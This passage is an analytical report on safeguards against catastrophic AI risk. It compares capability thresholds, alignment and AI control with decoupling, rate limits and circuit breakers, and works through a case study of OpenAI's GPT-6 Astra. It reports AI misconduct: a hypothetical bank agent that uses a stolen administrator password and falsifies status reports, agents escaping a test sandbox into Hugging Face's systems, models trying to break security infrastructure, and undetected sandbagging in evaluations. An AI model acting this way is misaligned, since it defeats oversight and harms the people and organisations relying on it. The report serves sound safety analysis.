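# Safeguards implied by capability-centred and complex-systems accounts of AI risk

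## Two accounts of where catastrophic AI risk comes from

People favour different safeguards against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI), depending largely on where they expect the harm to come from. Some worry mainly about what a very capable AI system could do, either on its own or in the hands of a user. Others worry mainly about what happens when many AI systems, people and institutions depend on one another, even if every AI system involved is ordinary and works properly. The word "catastrophic" has no agreed definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery, and calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

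### One payments failure, told twice

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs its payments with AI agents, which are programs that take actions themselves to carry out tasks, such as moving money or sending messages. One Friday morning the payments stop. Wages do not arrive, and by the afternoon two other banks that were waiting for incoming money have stopped paying too. This failure is far too small to be a catastrophe, but it could have happened in two quite different ways.

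Suppose that a single, very capable agent caused it. The bank had told the agent to keep the cash reserve above a target, and the agent worked out that the easiest way was to hold back outgoing payments. It found an administrator's password, used it to lift the limit on how long a payment may wait, and edited the status reports so that the staff noticed nothing. An engineer will want to fix the agent. The bank should have tested whether the agent could get hold of passwords, trained it not to use them, and kept it away from the payment limits in any case.

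Now suppose no agent did anything remarkable. A fraud-screening agent, slightly stricter after an update the night before, held a few hundred extra payments. A cash-management agent counted those payments as money about to leave and delayed other transfers to cover them. A customer-service agent told customers to retry payments that had not arrived. The retries looked like fraud, so the screening agent held more of them, and the loop repeated every few seconds. An engineer testing the agents one at a time would probably pass all three. The obvious repairs are to the connections between the agents: a cap on retries, a pause before the cash-management agent acts on screening data, an automatic halt when the queue grows too long, and a way for staff to release payments by hand.

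Neither set of repairs would do much to prevent the failure in the other story. A cap on repeat attempts would not stop an agent that has an administrator's password, and testing for password theft would not reveal a problem with three agents that never steal one. The automatic halt might help in both cases if the capable agent could not switch it off.

Safety engineers have long been familiar with the pattern in the story without a culprit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past industrial disasters, draws on systems safety, whose practitioners hold that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended. They look for hazards, meaning states of the whole system that come before a loss, such as the self-reinforcing queue at the bank. They then redesign the system to remove those states or to recover from them.

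### The capability-centred framing

The capability-centred framing is the view that catastrophic risk comes mainly from what a highly capable AI system can do, whether it acts on its own or a user directs it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a full statement of the safeguards that go with this view. It sets out how a developer might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without severe harm to humanity, and defines four areas of risk. Misuse is harm that a user instructs the system to do. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly does against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system does without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms from the interplay of several people, organisations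 or AI systems, where changing only one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues confine themselves to misuse and misalignment. They address misuse with capability thresholds. A developer states a level of ability in advance, tests for it, and adds specified safeguards once a model reaches it. Their first defence against misalignment is alignment itself, making the system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Their second is AI control, measures such as monitoring and restricted access that are meant to prevent serious harm even if alignment has failed.

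They leave structural risks out for a practical reason. They regard these as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own remedy, and the remedy often involves new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. That seems a fair division of labour, but it leaves the second story about the bank largely outside the plan. That story may not fit the definition of structural risk comfortably either, because undoing the screening agent's update, a single change to one system, would have prevented that particular Friday's failure, although nobody could have identified that change on Thursday.

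### The complex-systems framing

The complex-systems framing is the view that catastrophic risk comes mainly from interactions among AI systems, people, institutions and infrastructure, even where no single part is superhuman or faulty. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact "in a non-simple way". Simon's point was that even someone who knows the properties of every part and the laws of their interaction may find it hard in practice to work out how the whole will behave.

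Feedback loops and cascades are the two features of such systems that matter most for catastrophe. In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes its input. For example, programs that predict house prices influence what people pay, and those prices then shape the next predictions. In a cascade, damage spreads from one network to another and sometimes back again, as when a power cut takes down internet connections and the loss of those connections causes further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI adds to both, partly because many applications rely on the same few underlying models and may therefore fail together. They also argue that commercial incentives can be enough to cause extreme harm, even without a defect in any AI system, if they lead companies to use AI in high-stakes settings without adequate safeguards.

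AI agents can also pass errors to each other directly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among the risks of groups of agents, and attributes it mainly to agents relying on and trusting other agents even when those agents are doing something harmful. The bank's cash-management agent did this when it accepted the screening agent's output without checking it.

### Complexity, coupling and normal accidents

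Much of the vocabulary here predates modern AI. *Normal Accidents* (1984), sociologist Charles Perrow's study of high-risk technologies, classifies systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Systems with little of it are linear, meaning that one step follows another in an expected order. Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part affects the others. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to intervene, while loose coupling allows delays, substitutes and other routes to the same goal. The two dimensions vary independently, and Perrow gives examples of all four combinations.

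| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a failed part is easy to understand, but nobody can isolate it, so other parts fail too | Nuclear power plant: small failures combine in ways nobody expected and spread quickly |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a fault in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end | University: many things affect each other, but a substitute can teach the class and a dean can reverse a bad decision |

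A normal accident arises from unforeseen interactions in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that he calls such accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is inherent in the system and trying harder will not remove it, though they may be very rare. His central case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four things went wrong in 1979. Three of these failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

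A system's position on the chart is partly a matter of choice. Perrow notes that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control. For systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, he recommends similar redesigns, or else scaling the systems back or abandoning them.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that normal accident theory applies to AI, well before today's agents existed. Many AI systems are opaque, which makes their interactions hard to foresee, and those connected to markets or computer networks act faster than a human supervisor can follow. He made an exception for uses in which slow human organisations stand between the output and its effects, such as software that advises on criminal sentences. That software may well be biased,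 but people have time to catch its errors. He proposed loosening the coupling, reducing the opacity, limiting the speed and varying the designs in use, though he called these repairs largely speculative. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, go further, arguing that a normal accident involving AI will eventually happen because algorithms will increasingly interact with each other directly.

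There are good reasons to be careful in applying Perrow's theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique by systems-safety researchers, credits him with seeing the difficulties but finds him needlessly pessimistic about what engineers can do about them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end civilisation, treats the theory only as a starting point, because anyone who applies it to a particular use of AI still has to show which interactions matter.

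Perrow's own later observations are perhaps the strongest reason not to assume that a theory of accidents also explains catastrophes. He judged that none of the famous disasters he reviewed from the years after his 1984 book, including Chernobyl and the gas release at Bhopal in India, was truly a normal accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in every case. He also reported a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal but did not become catastrophes because other necessary conditions were missing. When many computers failed to handle the date change at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. His theory suits a single plant or trading network better than a whole society. Someone who expects catastrophe from interacting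 AI systems must therefore also argue that AI is tightening the links between systems that used to fail separately. That could well turn out to be true, but it does not follow from Perrow's theory.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The distinction between the two framings is easy to confuse with a related one from philosophy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive and accumulative routes to existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the possibility that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, its capacity to withstand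 and recover from harm, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's illustration of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left institutions weak and people distrustful. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Unrest follows, governments can no longer coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without this earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

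The paperclip story clearly fits the capability-centred framing and the 2040 story mostly fits the complex-systems framing, but the match is only partial. One reason is that Kasirzadeh's distinction combines the source of the harm with its pace, and the two can vary independently. A complex system can fail suddenly. Grey and Segerie call such cases "decisive systemic risks" and give the example of the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another in a spiral and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. No superintelligence was involved, and no program needed to pursue a harmful goal. A highly capable system could also do its harm slowly. Grey and Segerie describe a misaligned AI that gradually steers political and economic institutions towards its own goals while seeming to serve people.

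The 2040 story mixes the two accounts. Its trigger is a deliberate attack that depends on AI capabilities, and private laboratories in the story already use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities might have helped as much as stronger institutions. Kasirzadeh accepts something close to this and proposes central oversight of advanced AI development alongside a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage in particular sectors.

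### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

If neither the speed of a disaster nor the presence of a powerful model determines which framing a safeguard follows, the comparison needs more specific criteria. This report uses the four questions below, though none of the works discussed above proposes them as a test.

| Question | Capability-centred answer | Complex-systems answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do people assess? | A model | A connected system |
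| What triggers action? | A level of capability | A condition of the system |
| Where does the measure act? | On the model | On its connections, or on society |
| What counts as success? | Preventing the harmful event | Limiting the harm |

At the bank, every question gets the capability-centred answer for a test for password theft before the agent goes into service, and the complex-systems answer for the automatic halt on a growing queue, a simple form of what engineers call a circuit breaker. Many safeguards get a mix of answers. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to find and patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that attackers with access to a dangerous model still could not do severe harm. This measure responds to what models can do, which is capability-centred, but it acts on society. AI control also gets mixed answers, since much of it works by restricting what a model can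 reach.

The capability-centred account has its largest practical advantage in setting triggers for safeguards, because a developer can at least write down a test score that counts as dangerous. For the complex-systems account, Kolt and colleagues call for risk thresholds suited to such systems, and Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that would show when accumulated damage nears a critical point, but she does not say where that point would lie.

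The two accounts differ in emphasis, and one person can hold both. Shah and colleagues state that their risk areas overlap and that many real scenarios will mix several of them. Eight months after their paper, another Google DeepMind group, which also included Shah's co-author Sébastien Krier, took up part of what the paper had set aside. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of coordinating agents, none of which has it alone. They propose controlled markets in which such agents would deal with one another under supervision. The danger they describe is a capability that comes from the connections between agents.

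## Alignment, control and restrictions triggered by capability

In the first version of the bank's failure, the agent did damage because it could find and use an administrator's password. A weaker agent with the same plan would have failed. People who hold the capability-centred view want protections in place before a model can do such things, and want them to become stricter as models improve.

### The case for acting on capability

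OpenAI argued for this position repeatedly in 2026, largely because of one of its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) starts from the premise that the risks of building and testing a model grow with the model's abilities. The premise also applies to misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues that power is badly balanced if one person with bad intentions can easily hurt thousands of people or more. On this view, a malicious person with a weak model is a much smaller problem.

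An accident of Perrow's kind requires several failures to coincide by chance, but an attacker can search for a combination that works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes a model the company was about to release, reports a test using jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, to seek forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried twenty jailbreaks on Astra would still have about an 83% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI puts further filters around the model, so this does not estimate how often Astra helps criminals. But a defence that would rarely fail by chance can still be weak against someone who keeps trying. One of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore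 gives the attacker a set number of attempts and passes the model only if it withstands all of them.

Safeguards may have to withstand the AI system itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it. Hacking ability is especially worrying because a model that can hack may be able to get past the measures meant to contain it.

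Finally, some failures allow no second attempt. Societies have usually made technology safer by learning from accidents, as when stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the flash crash of 2010. That works only if people can recover from the first accident. The clearest example in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, is a model that helps an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known biological agents. Such a pathogen could kill millions, and society would have few defences against it. Safeguards added only after evidence of harm would therefore come too late.

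This last premise is easier to accept for a pathogen than for a cyberattack. People can patch software and restore backups, and they have recovered from many serious attacks. But OpenAI argues in the framework that a model able to break into all software could let a single actor cause a catastrophe, for example through military or industrial systems. That seems plausible but less certain, and the argument for acting early on hacking ability depends more on the other two premises.

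By the end of November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken this reasoning further, calling in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would apply to the capability itself, in addition to any safeguards around it.

### What each measure does

Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and attempts something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000. If other safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, one of the hundred daily attempts still succeeds. Alignment reduces the number of attempts, and control reduces the share that succeed. Where the harmful attempts come from users, restricting access reduces the number of people who can make them. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, because a more capable model might be harder to align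 and harder to contain for the same reasons.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test from hacking tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible. The models could attempt the task honestly or try to break into the security infrastructure around it. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

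A result of zero is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of temptation in one simulated setting. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

In AI control, the developer limits what the model can access, monitors what it does and keeps the means to stop it, so that an attempt at harm fails or does little damage. These measures do not depend on the developer knowing the model's actual aims.

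Control costs money and can interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI does not regard monitoring as a substitute for alignment, and hopes that future models will behave well enough that the monitors never have to intervene.

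Restrictions limit who can use an ability, or which parts of it they can use. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could use the released model to review code for security weaknesses but not to create exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such weaknesses. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more of this work through a programme called Daybreak.

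A restriction of this kind works only while the developer controls access to the capability. A thief who copied the model would escape every limit on its use, which is one reason OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra. A rival can also train another model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, explains that the second model can pick up hacking skills without the refusals that came with them. The company reports that it now better protects the model's hidden reasoning, which is the best material for this training. In its tests, attackers recovered that reasoning 54.0% of the time from Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. These results cover only one way of copying a model's capabilities, while nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors obtain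 powerful AI, has to address all of them.

OpenAI uses the three measures together, in proportions that vary by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and then protection against misuse and misalignment after public release.

### How a capability threshold works

It is not obvious when to apply any of these measures. Strict isolation would be wasteful for a model that can barely write a working program but essential for one that can break into a power station. Capability thresholds set the point in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds that developers' policies commonly include tests designed not to underestimate a model's abilities and a commitment to halt development if a model gains a dangerous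 ability before the safeguards for it are ready.

The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company tracks an area of ability only if it can trace a plausible path to such harm and can measure the ability. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in that way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or beyond feasible repair. Three areas currently meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI.

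These conditions can rule out some risks before any testing begins. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk would be unlikely to meet them, because each disruption she describes is small and repairable when it happens, and no test of a single model would measure their total. The feedback loop between the bank's three agents would also fail to meet them, even on a much larger scale, unless someone could identify an ability of one model that closely tracked the danger. The threshold method suits the capability-centred account partly because the conditions chosen for it are ones that capability-based risks can meet.

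The developer uses the threat model to set a threshold and design evaluations, which are tests of how close a model is to that threshold. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Its definitions of these levels for cybersecurity refer to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker, and to hardened systems, which their owners have taken special care to protect.

| | High | Critical |
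|---|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
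| **When safeguards apply** | Security controls during development; other safeguards before release or large-scale use inside the company | During development as well, whether or not the company plans a release |
| **What OpenAI requires** | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

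The line between High and Critical is less sharp than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says a model can qualify as High by developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, so zero-day exploits appear at both levels. The levels differ in how many systems the model can attack, how serious the flaws are and how little help it needs, and somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many". A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. Its author was also concerned that a model might greatly increase what human hackers can do well before it automated their work.

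In the final step, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide whether to delay a product therefore work for the company that would lose money from the delay.

### GPT-6 Astra from August to November 2026

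OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity capability since February 2026. In early August, internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, showed a large improvement in programming and hacking. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that the model might have reached the next level, Critical. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out.

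The wording puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Before it had a demonstration that Astra was Critical, OpenAI began to isolate the model more strictly, restricted its access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Waiting for a confirmed finding would have left Astra under weaker protection for another three and a half weeks.

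OpenAI's response was also narrower than the halt in its own framework. On 18 August, it reported that much of the work on Astra remained paused, while some training and testing continued under the stricter controls. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was on hold until 28 August. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that it was using the time to work out what Critical safeguards should be. But it had left that standard undefined in the framework since April 2025, as the critique of the framework had pointed out, and it defined much of the standard after the model had arrived.

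OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, based on automated tests and the work of security experts, who tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model combined a series of exploits to escape the protective layer around a web page and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

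OpenAI then said the safeguards had to address two dangers, that malicious users might exploit the model and that the model might take harmful, unauthorised actions. The company judged the remaining risk low enough to begin releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. On 5 November it gave selected customers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a separate tier of access for these customers, whose authorised work includes testing defences by attacking them.

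The mechanism succeeded in putting protection in place before release. OpenAI delayed parts of a valuable product, and outsiders got a restricted version. The mechanism was less successful in its other aim, which was to have protection in place before anyone used the ability. Astra could already do these things when OpenAI measured them, and the company strengthened the controls inside its laboratory only afterwards.

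OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company describes safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match.

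### Harm that depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that a developer can prevent misuse by changing the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to gain access to someone's account. The attacker might use AI to gather public information about a company's staff, choose a target and write a persuasive email. Each of these tasks looks innocent, and the model has no information about whether a marketing department or a thief will send the email. Refusing such requests would deny honest users a useful tool, while fulfilling them may help a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in the filters that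 catch suspicious emails, and they recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risk.

This is convincing for phishing, but thresholds are not meant for abilities like phishing. Criminals wrote effective phishing emails long before 2021, so the harm would not meet OpenAI's requirement that it be new. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to want a working attack on a hardened browser, so a developer can refuse nearly everyone who asks for one without depriving them of much.

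Some people have an innocent reason, though, and their requests look just like an attacker's. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as highly serious. If the model had refused, those flaws might still be there for someone else to find. The objection therefore applies again at the Critical level, but for fewer users.

OpenAI responds by getting some of the missing context from outside the model. It vets the customers for its most capable tools, looks for signs of misuse across several conversations, and has Astra refuse more when an account seems risky. This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes part of the point, because when identical requests can serve opposite purposes, preventing misuse depends mostly on the vetting rather than on the model's own judgement of the request.

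Context also matters in distillation. OpenAI notes that another model could learn offensive skills from many harmless answers about programming and defence. As with the thief's email, no single answer would give a developer grounds for refusal.

The phishing argument counts heavily against relying on refusals to stop misuse and moderately against vetting. It hardly counts against the alignment and control measures that deal with a system's own unwanted actions. When a model breaks out of a test environment on its own initiative, for example, there is no user whose hidden purpose it would need to guess.

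### What evaluations can miss

A threshold also requires the developer to measure ability correctly, and Astra's results show how hard that is. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

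The worry about training data did not change the conclusion, but a perfect score also cannot show how much further the ability goes. Android Central reports that Astra scored much lower, 42.4%, on ExploitGym, another measure of hacking skill. A developer with a 50% threshold would have placed the same model above it on one test and below it on the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that the tasks easiest to test are often the least like real work. They mention a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Developers also make plain mistakes in testing. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's published scores on health questions nearly three weeks after release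 because it had set up the test wrongly.

Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. OpenAI accepts in its framework that a single round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The 2025 critique objects that a safety test should find the maximum, and suggests adding a safety buffer to allow for abilities that better testing might have found.

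A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the safety overview, Astra did this in evaluations without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to. The company stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. The result still undermines the framework's planned response to sandbagging, which is to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit. OpenAI can do neither with much confidence if it doesn't notice the sandbagging.

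Testing can itself be dangerous. In the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran its agents with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. A developer may underestimate a model if it tests with all protections on, but removing them exposes the developer and others to whatever the model does.

These weaknesses cast much more doubt on a finding that a model is below the threshold than on a finding that it is above it. A model may fall below the threshold only because the testers did not ask in the right way, but a working exploit against a hardened browser proves that the model can produce one, whatever is wrong with the benchmark. Later evidence also supports the finding on Astra. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber is a more specialised model and the figures are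 the company's own, but they make it hard to attribute the Critical rating to tests that overstated the model's abilities.

It is sensible to treat the two results differently, and OpenAI has done so at least twice. It planned for each new model as though the model could reach High capability, and it tightened security around Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability. A wider safety margin means that a developer will more often restrict a model that was safe to release, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to keep the margin thin.

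Outside scrutiny may help with that pressure. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, and that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Independent assessors have less reason to want a reassuring answer. Like OpenAI, though, they will still have to work out whether a model that did badly on a test could have done better.

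## Decoupling, rate limits and circuit breakers

A pause between agents, a cap on retries or an automatic halt might have prevented the bank's second failure, but better tests of individual models would not have. These three repairs are small examples of decoupling, rate limits and circuit breakers. People who use such safeguards assume that something will eventually go wrong, and try to keep the failure small or slow enough for someone to deal with.

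### Decoupling

Decoupling loosens what Perrow called tight coupling. Designers remove or weaken connections, so that a failure in one part has fewer ways to reach the next. A short calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, and each of those causes R more. A single failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is

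1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each AI agent in a company sends its output to nine others, and a bad output makes a receiving agent fail one time in ten, each failure causes an average of 0.9 further failures (R = 0.9). One initial failure then leads to an expected total of 10, including the first. If the company removes half the connections, R falls to 0.45 and the expected total falls to about 1.8.

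The gain is this large only because R started close to 1. Halving R again, to 0.225, lowers the total only from about 1.8 to 1.3. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, though in practice the cascade ends when nothing is left to break or someone intervenes.

Cascade sizes can also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent random events, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others, but the total number of failures in a cascade has a standard deviation of 30. At R = 0.45 the standard deviation is about 1.6. A company with R near 1 could therefore see many harmless failures before a ruinous one.

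R may rise during a real cascade, as it did in the bank's loop of retries. The calculation also covers only failures that travel along connections. A common-cause failure, such as a faulty update to a model that every agent uses, could hit all the agents at once, however few connections they have.

Tomašev and colleagues propose decoupling at two levels in their controlled markets for AI agents. They would keep the whole market apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect in the real world. Inside the market, firewalls would separate its compartments. An agent that runs code could not directly call an agent with access to data; it would have to send requests through a slower gateway that the operator monitors.

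The drawback of this is what they call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, and every channel through which they do so can also carry a failure. Complete separation would be safest but nearly useless. Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that human checkers could keep up if agents sent them more requests than they could read. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a capable system may get through the barrier anyway. Cutting links indiscriminately may also remove a means of recovery, because connections can carry help as well as harm. For example, a bank that runs short of cash may survive by borrowing from the banks it is connected to.

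Some experimental evidence supports separating the components of AI systems. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-component test system that finds documents, writes answers with a language model and calls outside tools, then deliberately introduced faults with and without various protections. One protection gave each component its own memory, connections and usage allowance, so that one tool could not use up the others' share. This reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%, while peak memory use rose by 18%. The components still sent each other work. The protection removed only their dependence on a shared pool of resources, which a diagram of the system can easily leave out.

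### Rate limits

The number of actions a runaway system takes before someone stops it is its rate multiplied by the response time. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute will take 30,000 if its overseers need 30 minutes to stop it. A cap of 10 a minute reduces that to 300. To get the same result without the cap, the overseers would have to notice the problem and stop the agent within 18 seconds.

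Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had no effective limit of this kind on 1 August 2012. It had just made a mistake installing new code in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The mistake activated an old, defective function that did not register completed orders, so the software kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 90,000 a minute, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News quotes the regulator's finding that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The firm lost over $460 million.

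The software did this much damage because it was fast and directly connected to the market, not because it had remarkable abilities. Knight could also have acted sooner, since an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

A fixed cap low enough to help might also have held up trading on any busy morning. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a more precise control that compared the orders leaving the software with the orders entering it. Even a generous limit of 100 outgoing orders per customer order would have stopped the software at 21,200 outgoing orders.

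Brokers already had a legal duty to control such risks under the SEC's market access rule, which was adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight had risk controls, but the SEC found that the firm's reviews mostly checked whether existing controls worked as intended, when it should also have considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

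A cap can also protect less than the arithmetic suggests. A hundred agents each limited to 10 actions a minute can together take 1,000, so the limit has to cover the group. The response time may also be much longer than 30 minutes. Paul and Nandy also analysed 150 reports of failures in AI systems. Crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, but failures in which the system kept producing plausible but wrong output took an average of 4.2 days. An agent limited to 10 actions a minute could take about 60,000 in that time.

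Rate limits are suited to harm that builds up through many small actions, which is much of what the complex-systems account predicts. They don't help against a single action that is disastrous in itself, such as giving a terrorist the missing step in making a pathogen.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a softer version, a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. An agent's owner would hardly notice the tax on ten messages but would notice it on a million. They accept that such a tax would have its own risks and drawbacks.

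### Circuit breakers for agent markets

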